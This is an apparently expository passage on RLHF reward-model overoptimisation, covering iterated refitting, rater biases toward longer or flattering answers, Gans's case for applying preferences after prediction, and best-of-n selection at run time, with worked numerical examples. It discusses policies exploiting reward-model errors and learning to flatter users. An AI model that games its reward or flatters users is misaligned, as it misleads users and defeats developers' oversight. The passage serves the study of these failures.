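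Commitment is easier for a developer than for a search engine, because the policy forms no expectations about later weights and responds only to the reward that training applies. The developer will still be tempted to raise the weight, because the reward model will look more reliable at a low weight than it would at a higher one. Competition may add to this temptation. Frankel and Kartik expect rival colleges to rely on test scores as heavily as the fixed point implies, since a college that alone gave scores less weight would admit weaker students. Rival developers could face similar pressure if users choose whichever model pleases them most at first.

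### Errors that survive every refit

Refitting makes the reward model match the raters' judgments more closely, so it can't remove the raters' own biases. In the earlier length example, each refit would again favour the longer, worse answer. If raters like flattery, every new reward model will still give C its 2 points.

More rounds can make such a bias more harmful. A developer who refits expects to train further safely, and the extra training gives the policy more opportunity to exploit any bias the raters still have. The raters may also get worse as training continues, as they did in the earlier question-answering experiment. Later rounds would then start from poorer labels than the first.

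Experiments with a gold reward can't detect this problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a large reward model in place of human labellers, as Gao and colleagues did. Refitting there brings the learned reward closer to the measure that defines success. With human raters, refitting only brings the learned reward closer to their judgements, so the c·d·log k estimate describes a gain in rater approval.

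### Learning first and applying preferences later

Refitting and discounting both put the developer's preferences into the policy during training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues for keeping them out where possible. His main model is a predictor that estimates the probability q that something is true, such as that an answer is unacceptable. A user then decides whether to act on it, and the best rule is to act when

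q ≥ (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A developer can train the predictor to report accurate probabilities and apply this threshold afterwards, or penalise one kind of mistake more during training. If the predictor could learn fine distinctions without difficulty, both methods would lead to the same decisions. In practice, limited data and regularisation make these distinctions hard to learn, and Gans shows that unequal penalties can reduce the benefit of learning them. The predictions then move towards the average.

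Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 7 and a miss a loss of 3, so the threshold for acting is 0.7. An accurate predictor reports 0.2 for half of the cases and 0.8 for the rest. Acting only on the second group gives an average loss of 1.0 per case. If a predictor trained with these losses built in reports only 0.4 and 0.6, the user never acts and the average loss rises to 1.5. Changing the threshold later cannot restore the distinction between the 0.2 and 0.8 cases.

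The theorem assumes that built-in costs always reduce the value of extra information to the training process. For a common weighted loss, Gans shows that this holds across all probabilities only if neither weight exceeds 1. Doubling both weights leaves the developer's preferences unchanged but can break the condition, so the result depends on the scale of the loss as well as on those preferences.

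The conclusion also reverses when users find detailed probabilities too demanding. Let Δ_V be the decision value lost by building preferences in, Δ_I the amount of information the user no longer has to process, and κ the cost of attention per unit of information. If users would consult either predictor, building preferences in is better when

κ × Δ_I > Δ_V

At a threshold of 0.5, for example, predictions of 0.65 and 0.95 lead to the same action, so reporting both as 0.80 doesn't affect the decision and requires somewhat less attention from users. Built-in preferences are also better if users would ignore the detailed predictor but consult the simpler one. Gans notes that a developer can often avoid the choice by keeping the accurate predictor and showing users a simple recommendation.

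### Changing the weight at run time

For language models, Gans treats RLHF as building preferences into the policy. The alternative is to sample several outputs from a less specialised model and use a reward model to choose among them. If the reward is right and the objective stays fixed, RLHF helps and avoids the need to sample several outputs. If objectives vary, a strongly trained policy may no longer produce the outputs that a different objective would favour.

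In the business-plan example, the reference policy gives the blunt answer A 60% of the time, the tactful answer B 30% and the flattering answer C 10%. If a developer puts a weight of 0.6 on the user score, draws 16 outputs and picks the one with the highest total reward, that output is C 81% of the time. Lowering the weight to 0.4 makes the same procedure select B more than 99% of the time, with no retraining.

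Now suppose the developer had trained the policy with the weight of 0.6, so that it produces C 71% of the time, B 29% and A 0.1%. A sample of 16 outputs would still nearly always include a B, so a later change of weight could undo the flattery. But any users who want bluntness would need A, which the sample would include only about 2% of the time, whereas 16 outputs from the reference policy would almost always include it.

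Gans's proof compares a strongly trained policy with an ideal selector that can find the best of all possible outputs, but a real selector can only choose among outputs the model has already generated. If the original model produces the best answer once in a thousand attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. Where that is too slow or expensive, Gans accepts training the preference into the model and recommends a stronger KL penalty to limit both the loss of flexibility and the exploitation of reward errors.

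Errors in the reward model also affect selection among outputs at run time, and always picking the highest-scoring of many samples exploits those errors much as training does. But a developer who discovers an error can immediately lower the reward model's weight or draw fewer samples, while a policy that has already learned to exploit the error may need another training run.
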